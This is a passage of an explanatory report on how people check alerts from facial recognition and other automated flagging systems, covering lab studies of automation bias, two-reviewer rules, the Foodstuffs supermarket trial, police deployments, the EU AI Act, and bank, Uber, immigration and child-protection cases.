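People may get worse at spotting something if they rarely see it. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when 50% of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only 10% were. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) found that this problem also affects professional security staff looking for rare fake IDs.

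Kokje and colleagues compared accuracy on sets of 40 pairs that contained 20, 4 or 2 mismatches (50%, 10% or 5%) and found no significant difference. But 4 or 2 mismatches are too few to rule out an effect, and participants were more likely to answer "match" in those sets.

False alerts can be much rarer than this in practice. Only about one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2024–25 was wrong. If the effect holds at such low rates, officers may be worst at noticing false alerts from the most accurate systems. Having fewer false alerts would still be a benefit, but the human check would be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

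When most alerts are false, staff may come to respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem called alarm fatigue. This could explain why Rite Aid's staff recorded no outcome for most alerts, but so could a lack of time or managers who didn't enforce the rule.

None of these face-matching experiments tested alarm fatigue directly. The nearest evidence is that Carragher and Hancock's participants seem to have discounted the computer that was barely better than guessing, even when they did not know how inaccurate it was. This was sensible in a test that took about 18 minutes. A guard who learns to discount alerts over several months may also ignore a correct one about someone violent.

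The evidence on time pressure is better. Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own without seeing the faces again. They switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of pairs shown for 2 seconds and 14.8% of pairs shown for 10 seconds. They relied on the system more when they had less time, which helped them because it was usually right.

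Seeing a wrong answer from the system made people less accurate at every speed. Their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its starting level when they had 2 seconds, and by 31% when they had 10. But the system made only two errors at each speed, and the difference between speeds was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that hurried people rely more on the software, but doesn't yet show that they accept more of its mistakes.

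Confidence also affected how often participants switched to the system's answer. Those who had been guessing switched about a third of the time, while those who had been "definitely" sure switched about 7% of the time. These shares were almost the same whether the system was right or wrong, so confident participants were less likely to follow bad advice but also less likely to benefit from good advice.

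### When people catch the system's errors

One proposed remedy for anchoring is to have people judge the faces before they see the software's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, with 86 people and software that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants first judged each pair on their own. They saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds.

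They got 93.17% of the pairs right, only about one more correct answer in every 150 pairs than the system alone. This is a rare case of people and software together beating the software, but the result was not significantly better than when the same people saw the system's answer from the start.

The improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. On the pairs the system got wrong, participants were right 74% of the time before they saw its answer and about 62% afterward, because some changed their minds. When they could see the system's answer from the start, they were right on about 72% of these pairs.

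Kokje and colleagues point out that people who judged first were less likely to accept a wrong answer once they had seen it, but this leaves out the pairs on which the participant and the system had made the same mistake. No warning appeared for those pairs because the two agreed. These shared mistakes are a serious problem for someone who resembles a person on a watchlist, since a likeness that leads the software to a false match can also mislead the person checking it.

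In another experiment in the same paper, 80 participants could choose whether to see the system's answer. They asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it. They mostly asked when they were unsure and then tended to follow whatever answer they saw.

It is also hard for shop staff to judge the faces before learning the software's answer, because an alert means the software has found a possible match. This would be easier for a supplier's analysts, who could review possible matches mixed with pairs that the supplier knows are different people.

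A more promising approach is to have the person and the software each rate how likely it is that two faces match, without seeing the other's rating, and then average the two. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which this produced better results than either alone. In one study, combining a single specialist examiner with an algorithm gave a perfect score.

This method works best when the person and the software make different mistakes. It also means the person doesn't have to decide when to trust the software, which people seem to do badly. But a formula can hide an obvious error, so staff would still need a way to stop an absurd match from going further.

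The skill of the person matters as well. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people who did very well with a computer's help tended to be good at matching faces without it. In the experiment with the three supposed systems, between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants beat the software in any given set of 48 pairs, though some of this was probably luck because the sets were short. Still, an average can hide some people who are very good at catching errors and others who should not be doing the job.

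### What training changes

Retraining staff after a wrongful accusation might help if they did not know the procedure. For example, clearer instructions about identifying the right customer might have stopped Sainsbury's staff from ejecting Warren Rajah. Training people to compare faces better is harder.

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses for staff in police, passport, border and intelligence agencies around the world. All taught some facial anatomy and a method of comparing faces feature by feature. They then tested 152 novices and 236 practitioners before and after four representative courses. Stewart and Kukucka, citing this study, describe the benefits of training as "small and inconsistent".

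Trainees can learn a lot on such a course without becoming more accurate. Someone may learn to describe the parts of an ear and still be unable to tell two similar men apart. A quiz at the end would test their knowledge, but it would take a test with new faces to show whether they had become better at checking alerts. Similarly, people who knew exactly how accurate Carragher and Hancock's computer was did not use it any better.

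Experience alone does not seem to help much either. The two studies of passport officers by White and his colleagues found no link between length of service and accuracy. Mueller and colleagues mention a German study in which passport officers outperformed novices, but the officers with the longest service tended to do worse. Perhaps the officers' initial training helped and the benefit faded.

Simple instructions have a poor record of reducing automation bias. Fysh and Bindemann's participants could not ignore the labels when the researchers asked them to, and Carragher and Hancock's participants accepted the computer's errors despite knowing it would make some. Experience may not protect people from other kinds of bias either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study of a mock crime scene in which misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as it did students.

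Managers could also hold staff accountable for their checks, or let trainees see the system fail. None of these face-matching experiments compared people who had to justify their decisions with people who did not. Kokje and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants. Participants still accepted some wrong answers, but every group was offered the bonus, so we can't tell whether it helped.

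Some indirect evidence supports showing trainees the system's failures. Kokje and colleagues describe one of Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, in which participants completed a round where every label was correct and received feedback on their answers. They then relied more on the labels and made more errors when wrong ones appeared. A demonstration in which the software always works could have the same effect on new employees. Including some realistic false alerts in training seems sensible, although these experiments did not test whether it helps people reject them later.

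Practice with feedback is the most plausible way to improve accuracy. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that training for staff who check IDs typically lasts between an hour and five days, and that most of it is not based on research. It recommends practising on varied photographs, including different pictures of the same person, and telling trainees how well they did. White and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which feedback and group decisions improved face matching. Group members would need to judge independently before talking, or one confident colleague could sway the others.

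Feedback is hard to give in ordinary work because staff often never learn whether an alert was right. If a worker rejects a correct alert, the flagged person walks away. A supplier could give feedback by sending occasional test alerts with known answers, as long as staff could not act on them against a real customer.

Organisations can also select staff who are better at matching faces. In the candidate-list experiment by White and colleagues, individual passport officers scored from 20% to 85%, a gap that no short course is likely to close. The researchers recommend selecting staff with tests that resemble the real task, which would cost little. A supermarket may have only two or three people on a shift, so it can hardly assign them by face-matching ability. But a supplier such as Facewatch could test the analysts who review matches before an alert goes out, and a police force could test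 the officers who monitor its cameras.

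## Setting the rule for checking before anyone acts

People often misjudge strangers' faces, so an escalation protocol that requires "human review" also has to specify who checks an alert, how many people must agree, what they may look at and what happens when they disagree.

The simplest rule is a check by one person. The ICO gives the example of a concert where a member of staff reviews each suggested match before anyone stops or questions the person. The regulator expects human input to be active and to have a meaningful influence on the outcome, so confirming every alert would not be enough. An organisation can also add a second reviewer, send the match to a specialist who works elsewhere, or require evidence from outside the recognition system, such as an identity document.

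### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer accepts 30% of wrong matches. A second reviewer is just as error-prone but judges without knowing the first one's answer, and staff act only if both accept the match. Then 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of wrong matches get through.

Now suppose the second reviewer hears the first one's answer and agrees with 80% of the wrong matches that the first accepted. Then 24% of wrong matches (0.3 × 0.8) get through, compared with 30% after one check, so the organisation is paying for a second check that adds little protection.

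The 80% figure is invented and may be too pessimistic, since a printed "same person" label had a much smaller effect on Howard and colleagues' volunteers. But a shop manager who has already decided is probably more persuasive than a label in a booklet, especially to their own staff.

Even reviewers who never speak to each other will make some of the same mistakes, because a close lookalike can fool most people. Suppose half of all wrong matches are easy to spot, and each reviewer accepts only 10% of them. The other half are lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 50% of those. Each reviewer still accepts 30% overall, but two separate reviewers would both accept 1% of the easy cases and 25% of the lookalikes. That is 13% of all wrong matches, instead of the 9% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A third reviewer would cut this to about 6%, and almost all the remaining wrong matches would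 be lookalikes.

The protocol also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. The table assumes 100 correct alerts and 100 wrong ones, and that each reviewer accepts 90% of the correct alerts and 30% of the wrong ones. In the third row, of the alerts the first reviewer accepted, the second accepts 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

| Rule | Correct alerts acted on | Wrong alerts acted on |
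|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 30 |
| Two separate reviewers, and both must accept | 81 | 9 |
| Second reviewer hears the first one's answer, and both must accept | 86 | 24 |
| Two separate reviewers, and either can accept | 99 | 51 |

If staff act whenever either reviewer accepts the match, two reviewers let through more wrong alerts than one.

Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring both to accept an alert spares 21 people a wrong response but also loses 9 correct alerts. By the benefit and harm points used earlier to compare thresholds, this is clearly worthwhile before calling the police, slightly worthwhile before starting a conversation, and not worthwhile if staff are only going to watch the person. A shop could therefore let one worker decide to watch someone but require two to agree before anyone asks the person to leave.

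### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket co-operative, used a two-person check when it trialled live facial recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, held an inquiry alongside the trial and concluded in June 2025 that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The office had also proposed the trial and advised on its safeguards. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, Sagen asks how much weight the office's conclusion deserves given that involvement.

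The watchlists were much narrower than Rite Aid's. They were for people whose behaviour had been seriously harmful, particularly if it was violent, and staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought was vulnerable. Each store had its own list, so an entry could not trigger false alerts across the country. According to *Facing the future*, by the law firm Simpson Grierson, when a face scored above the threshold, two trained staff had to verify the match before anyone decided how to respond.

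The Office of the Privacy Commissioner counted 225,972,004 face scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and 1,742 alerts, or about one alert for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts (69%). New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), reported that staff approached someone after about half of all alerts, which implies roughly 870 approaches. They approached the wrong person in nine cases and asked the shopper to leave in two of these, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

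So about 1% of approaches were known mistakes. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were wrong, staff caught 534 false alerts and acted on nine, which is far better than the 9% in the example above. However, some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been correct, and some mistakes may never have come to light, partly because the stores kept poor records. Staff may also have known some violent repeat offenders by sight, which would have made checking much easier.

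The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error. But when staff must confirm every match, approaching the wrong person always involves a human mistake, so we can't tell from this finding how often the software was at fault.

One of the shoppers was Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman who was at a New World store in Rotorua with her teenage son on her 47th birthday. *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024) reports her account. Two male staff told her that she had been "trespassed", meaning banned from the store, and had to leave. She gave them three forms of identification and told them that the picture on their phone, which seemed to show a Māori woman in a cap, was of someone else. They kept questioning her identity, and she left in tears after about 10 minutes.

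Foodstuffs said that a duty manager and a colleague had approached the woman, and that its team "didn't err on the side of caution". The company's rule required two trained people to verify the match, yet staff still confronted the wrong woman. If the colleague checked the match after the manager had accepted it, the second check may have added very little.

The inquiry found four factors behind one serious misidentification. Sagen reports that one was the company's failure to check the watchlist for poor photographs before the trial began. Later changes suggest there were other problems too. After two incidents in which misidentified people were harmed, Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5%. It also changed its standards for watchlist images, its rules for checking alerts and its staff training, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs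 facial recognition trial*.

No more harmful incidents followed. This is encouraging, but two incidents are too few to show that the changes worked. If the changes had come exactly halfway through the trial and had no effect, there would still have been a one in four chance of both incidents happening in the first half. Because Foodstuffs changed several things, nobody can tell which, if any, helped. The higher threshold would have reduced false alerts even if staff had checked them no better than before.

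Sagen also quotes the inquiry's estimate that the two-person check failed in up to 13 cases. In these cases, staff either approached someone before two authorised people had verified the match or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. A two-person rule is hard to follow when only one authorised worker is on shift. The protocol should specify what that worker may do alone, such as watching the person from a distance. Otherwise, the worker will have to choose between breaking the rule and ignoring someone who may be violent.

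Scarlatti, the firm Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour by about 16%. In *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, Foodstuffs North Island puts this at over 100 serious events prevented. But Scarlatti thought the system had most likely increased the chance of people being falsely approached, because staff were approaching more people.

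More people can be wrongly approached even if each approach becomes more accurate. Suppose staff relying on memory would have approached 300 people, six of them (2%) by mistake. With the system, they approached about 870, about nine of them (1%) by mistake, a 50% increase in mistaken approaches.

Scarlatti's director credited the approaches with about half of the reduction in harm, which would be about 50 serious events prevented, or between five and six for each known wrong approach. Many people would accept that trade if the events were assaults and the mistakes were brief, polite conversations. The trade looks worse if the mistakes resemble what happened to Solomon. The estimate of prevented harm is also uncertain, because the comparison with other stores had problems.

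Foodstuffs North Island now uses the technology permanently in 25 supermarkets, and its South Island counterpart uses it in three, according to Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. Before any permanent use, the commissioner wanted the company to review whether 92.5% was high enough and to update its written procedures to match what staff actually did. He also expected it to monitor whether skin tone affected the accuracy of matches and how stores responded to them.

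### How police operators judged alerts

Foodstuffs required two people to verify each match. Police in London and South Wales also normally had two operators check each alert, but left more of the decision to habit. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, describes early trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Researchers sat in the surveillance vans for about 35 hours in South Wales and over 50 hours in London. If the operators believed an alert was correct, they asked officers on the street to stop the person.

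The table's totals are sums of the researchers' figures for each deployment. Their text gives a slightly different total for London, in which operators believed 26 of 42 alerts.

| Deployments | Alerts | Alerts that operators believed | Matches confirmed by checking identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, Cardiff, 2017 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) | Not reported |
| Other South Wales deployments, 2017–18 | 268 | 80 (30%) | Not reported |
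| London, June 2018 to February 2019 | 43 | 27 (63%) | 9 (21%) |

In London, only a third of the alerts that operators accepted were confirmed as correct. Some of the rest may have been correct, because officers lost people in the crowd before they could check. If all the unconfirmed alerts were wrong, operators accepted 18 of the 34 wrong matches, or 53%.

London's way of settling disagreements probably contributed to this. Whenever operators disagreed about whether to stop someone, they ended up stopping the person, which is the "either can accept" rule from the earlier table. South Wales operators did not always do this, and they believed a smaller share of alerts, although that could also be because more of their alerts were wrong.

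The London operators had also heard a lot of praise for the software. At a briefing before a deployment in Stratford, an officer described it as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Operators believed all four alerts that day, but none proved correct. Operators first judged a match to be wrong on the third day that researchers observed, and after that they rejected alerts slightly more often. In South Wales, an operator whose van kept producing wrong alerts became more sceptical, while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests.

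Several other things made officers more likely to intervene:

- **Similarity scores.** South Wales Police trained operators to ignore the scores, but they often read high ones aloud. In London, a high score sometimes settled the decision to stop someone.
- **The alleged offence.** Some operators considered why the person was on the watchlist, which has no bearing on whether the two faces match.
- **Boredom.** The researchers suggest that after hours in which nothing happened, a rare alert was a welcome invitation to act.
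- **Distance.** When officers stood close to the cameras, operators had very little time to judge a match before the person had walked past.

In Stratford, after a day of inactivity, the system matched a woman to an entry for serious firearms offences. The officers were too close to the camera to stop her before she walked into a busy shopping centre. They eventually found her, but she was the wrong person.

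Equipment failures shortened the check further. In Leicester Square, an operator's radio and tablet both failed, so he ran after the suspect himself, having decided almost instantly that the man was a match. When people later looked at the pictures properly, they noticed that the man on the watchlist had moles on his face, the man in the street had none, and their eyes were different colours. A second reviewer would have been little help without time to look at the pictures.

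A force could have fixed much of this easily by placing its officers further from the cameras, though they might have lost some people in the crowd. It could also have required both operators to record an answer before discussing the match.

An earlier study of the London trials found a "presumption to intervene" among officers, according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. Researchers from the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project observed the last six of ten deployments for the study. The trials used older software and small samples, so their error rates are a poor guide to current police systems, but officers with better software could still presume they should intervene.

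### The two-person rule in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Under Article 14, the organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

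The word "separately" matters because two colleagues who look at one screen and talk it over are closer to the 24% in the earlier example than to the 9%. The London practice of stopping someone when the operators disagreed would also break this rule, because both must confirm the match. The Act's preamble does allow the two people to work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

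The two-person requirement has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can remove it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police may have good reason to act on one person's judgement when a suspected attacker is walking into a crowd. But police and border officials can detain people, so a wrong match by them can do more damage than one in a shop.

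The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Sending the match to a specialist

A remote specialist can be better at comparing faces than the staff on shift, and has no angry customer or impatient manager nearby. UK police use something like this after a crime, when there is usually time to wait. The government guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains that officers who want to identify someone in camera footage send the images to a person trained to use the software. Facewatch's analysts are supposed to do a similar job for shops.

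A second reviewer catches more wrong matches when they judge independently of the first. If a specialist accepts 15% of wrong matches and a shop worker independently accepts 30%, only 4.5% get past both. But if the worker trusts the specialist and accepts 80% of the wrong matches the specialist passes, 12% get past both. That is still better than the 30% that would get past one shop worker alone, but worse than the 9% that would get past two shop workers judging separately.

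A remote check may have failed in Solomon's case. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori leaders question Bunnings' facial recognition rollout* (2026) reports an account from Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Māori and digital technology who advised the hardware chain Bunnings. Taiuru says the system's photograph of Solomon went to Australia, where people wrongly confirmed the match. Foodstuffs mentioned only the staff in the store when it explained the case at the time. If Taiuru is right, the match got past an additional check, which may have made the staff more confident in it.

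Bunnings has chosen to keep the check in its stores, where two staff members will review each match. All reviewers must take training that covers cultural safety, including respectful treatment of people with traditional Māori facial tattoos. Local staff may be better at telling apart people from groups they see every day, but Bunnings' choice isn't evidence of this.

A specialist who sees only photographs also can't prevent every mistake. Shop staff may still approach the wrong customer after a correct match, as they did with Warren Rajah. But staff can compare the picture with the person in front of them, see the person's height and hear what they say. The best use of a specialist is therefore to remove wrong matches before they reach the shop, while leaving staff free to decide that the specialist was wrong.

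### Evidence that can cancel a match

Additional reviewers who look at the same two photographs can all be fooled by the same resemblance. Evidence from another source is more useful because any errors in it are likely to have different causes.

Checking identity documents can change whether a match justifies action. Suppose that a match has a 70% chance of being right after review, that 80% of wrongly matched people can show genuine identification in their own name, and that 5% of people who really are on the watchlist carry convincing identification in another name. Among 1,000 such matches, 240 of the 300 wrongly matched people would show a document that contradicts the match, and so would 35 of the 700 listed people. Once someone has shown such a document, the chance that the match is right falls from 70% to 35 out of 275, or about 13%. That is below the 20% chance that staff needed in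 the earlier example to justify even watching a person.

Staff in Rotorua continued to challenge Solomon after she had shown three documents. Police in London treated Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, similarly after the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched him. Computer Weekly reports that officers held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had given them several identity documents. In both cases, staff had been shown evidence of the person's identity but either did not know that it should end the matter or did not believe it.

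An identity document can contradict a match only if the watchlist entry includes a name, and most of Rite Aid's entries did not. If a shop has listed an unknown person from a camera still, a driving licence shows who the customer is but not whether they are the person in the picture. This is a good reason to require a name before staff do anything more than watch the customer. Staff also shouldn't treat a lack of documents as confirmation of a match, since many people shop without carrying identification.

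Physical features can also rule out a match if they are hard to change and clearly visible in both pictures. In Leicester Square, different eye colours or a missing mole would have been enough. A blurry image may hide a mole, and poor light can make eyes look darker, so reviewers need to be sure that the difference is real. Clothing and hairstyles are weak evidence either way. In Rotorua, for example, many women are Māori and own a cap, so sharing those traits does little to show that two pictures are of the same woman.

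Similarities deserve less weight than differences, because a reviewer who finds the same jawline and nose learns little beyond what triggered the alert. One clear difference in a permanent feature can outweigh several such similarities.

Staff can settle other cases by checking records. Camera footage may show that the listed person left the shop an hour ago, or that the customer paid for the goods they supposedly stole, as in Byron Long's case. A second alert from the same watchlist photograph adds almost no evidence. Staff also should not count nervousness or a refusal to answer questions as confirmation. Computer Weekly cites the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who argue that an alert alone does not give police in England and Wales reasonable suspicion, so the person has no duty to answer.

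US immigration enforcement appears to have adopted the opposite rule. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph a person's face and compare it with government records. ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

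The fullest account comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. The news site Common Dreams quotes him as saying that ICE officials told the committee an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. This account describes permission to disregard documents, not an order to do so, and it is Thompson's summary of what officials said rather than a written instruction. The ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, called the practice "utterly, jaw-droppingly irresponsible" if the account is true.

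The government's own description of the technology doesn't support the word "definitive". The DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial copy of the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI systems, describes the databases behind Mobile Fortify as returning "possible matches". 404 Media also obtained a border official's testimony about a detained woman in Oregon for whom the app gave two different names, both wrong. Because the names differed, an officer could have known that at least one was wrong without checking any documents.

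ICE is reasonably concerned that a birth certificate, which carries no photograph, could belong to someone else. But that is a reason to look for more evidence when a certificate conflicts with a face match. Mobile Fortify can also capture fingerprints, and comparing fingerprints would not produce the same errors as comparing faces. An officer could also check the certificate with the office that issued it. Until one of these checks resolves the conflict, the officer has only a possible match and a document that contradicts it.

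## Deciding how much freedom staff have to reject a flag

Checking a flag protects people only if the checker is allowed to reject it. A bank that flags accounts for suspected fraud could choose among three rules. It could freeze every flagged account automatically. It could freeze flagged accounts unless an analyst writes down a reason not to or gets a manager's approval. Or it could let the analyst decide, using the flag as one piece of evidence.

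An automatic rule is fast and treats everyone alike, but it makes the bank act on every mistake the software makes. Discretion lets staff correct those mistakes, but also make new ones or act on prejudice. The effect of a default rule depends on how much effort it takes to reject a flag.

The official description of a procedure can be misleading. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania labels some reports of child abuse or neglect "mandatory screen-in", but staff can decline to investigate them if a supervisor agrees, so investigation is the default rather than a requirement. Uber told a Dutch court that its employees reviewed every fraud flag before closing a driver's account, but the judges concluded that the review was barely more than a formality.

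### Freezing accounts automatically

During the pandemic, Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment benefits through prepaid cards. Many cardholders reported transactions they had not made. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, examined how the bank handled these reports and set out its findings in a *Consent Order* (2022). The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

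Until late September 2020, the bank's staff could investigate a customer's report of theft by checking where the transaction took place, watching footage from the cash machine or contacting the customer. Then the number of reports surged, and the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically rejected it and, for most of the following months, also froze the customer's account. Customers who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of their benefits.

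CFPB investigators found that a significant number of criminals were filing false claims, but the bank knew that the filter could not identify them reliably. In an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would take "a detailed review of specific accounts", which the volume of reports made "unmanageable".

The bank relied on the filter alone for reports from over 100,000 people. The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports from customers whom the bank had wrongly turned down this way. The bank also ran the filter on old cases in California and took back money it had already refunded on more than 11,000 reports.

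Customers went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. Californians who phoned for help spent hours on hold, and agents told some of them that the state had ordered the freeze, when the bank had. To regain access, most had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1% of its calls. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. The agents who answered the phone apparently could not reverse a freeze themselves.

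In March 2021, the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by verifying their identity with the bank. The filter still made the decision, but a wrong decision was easier to undo. The ease of undoing mistakes can matter as much as the filter's precision. Suppose that freezing a fraudster's account saves $1,000, while freezing an innocent customer's account costs them $50 a day. By the formula used earlier to compare thresholds, a two-day freeze is worthwhile if at least 9% of flags are correct, but a 40-day freeze only if at least 67% are.

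A short automatic hold may be reasonable when stolen money could disappear within minutes, as long as the bank has enough staff to review the holds quickly. Bank of America automated its decisions because it lacked the staff to review them, and that shortage also made it harder to correct them.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and a separate banking regulator fined it $125 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The CFPB's order bans the bank from freezing these accounts or rejecting customers' reports based solely on an automated filter.

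### Human review in name only

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud by its drivers, such as repeatedly cancelling rides. It said that a team in Kraków investigated each flag, and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. In 2021, a court in Amsterdam accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2023, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reported. It found that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024).

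Four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts, and three of them won on this point, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber had sent the three a message that did not say what they had done wrong, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or asked for their side. The court also had no examples or figures on cases where the Kraków team had spoken to a driver before deciding, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really made the decision.

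A rule that two people must agree can look strict and still protect nobody. Uber's protocols required its reviewers to consider facts beyond the software's output, but Uber could not show what they had considered in these cases. A company in this position would need records of what its reviewers looked at and how often they rejected a flag. A very low rejection rate would not show whether the reviews work, because it could mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers approve whatever it flags.

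The court applied Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. With some exceptions, the article bars organisations from making decisions about people solely by automated means if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing a driver's account had both kinds of effect, because it ended a contract and cut off the driver's income.

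Only meaningful human review takes a decision outside this ban. BDK Advokati concludes from the Uber case that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who can only click "confirm" does not meet this test.

A company also can't avoid the rule by passing its score to another company. In a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, an adviser to the EU's highest court argued in March 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court agreed that December. A similar argument could apply to a fraud score that one company sells and another follows almost every time.

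In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, with no human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case.

Uber plans to appeal. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber also said it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If the decision stands, even a short automatic suspension may break European law when it stops someone from earning a living. That would limit how far companies could use the argument for automatic holds.

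### Making a flag harder to reject

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that refer to recommendations on deportation and immigration bail conditions. The group found that officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

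The Home Office instead says, in an account the ICO quotes in a published case, that the tool only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject them, and that there are no targets for either. Both descriptions can be true, because officials may be free to reject a recommendation and still have a reason to avoid doing so.

The extra work of rejecting a recommendation could stop officials from correcting errors they spot. Suppose an official has three hours to deal with 60 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Accepting one takes two minutes, while rejecting one takes ten because the official must write an explanation. Accepting the 40 correct recommendations and rejecting the other 20 would take 280 minutes, 100 more than the official has. To deal with all 60 in three hours, the official can reject at most seven, even if they spot every error. If accepting and rejecting both required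 a short reason and took three minutes, the official could finish all 60 in time and reject as many as necessary.

These numbers are invented, and Privacy International's documents do not show how often officials accept bad recommendations. Lawyers for people in immigration detention told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept the tool's advice without recording reasons. This makes it hard for a lawyer to find out whether anybody thought about the case. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about this tool and another in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

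Allegheny County's child protection hotline offers some evidence of how a default rule changes behaviour. Since August 2016, hotline workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on a child's estimated risk of later being placed in foster care or reported again. If the estimated risk of foster care is high enough, the report is also labelled "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

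De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared decisions before and after this change. Among reports that qualified for the label under the researchers' recalculated scores, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff still investigated about 45% of all reports, so they were mostly choosing different families. The score and the approval rule began at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the trouble of asking a supervisor.

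### What child protection workers did with their discretion

Allegheny County's software miscalculated some of the information behind its scores, so it wrongly labeled some reports "mandatory" and gave others scores that were too low. This gave De-Arteaga and her colleagues an unusual chance to see whether staff could catch the software's errors.

Staff investigated 66% of all reports that carried the label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at spotting wrong labels, but still investigated most of the families labeled by mistake.

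This benefit is modest. If 20 of every 100 labels were wrong, then at these rates staff would drop about 9 of the wrongly labelled reports and 25 of the correctly labelled ones. The label would be correct in 83% of investigations, compared with 80% if staff investigated every labelled report. However, dropping a correctly labelled report is not always a mistake, because a worker may know that a colleague visited the family recently or that the caller's complaint was trivial.

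Discretion seems to have helped more when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. They appear to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

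De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still see the county's original records and had learned to do the job without a score. They could therefore notice things the faulty calculation had missed. New employees who have always worked with the score might not do as well, and neither might a shop worker who sees only two photographs.

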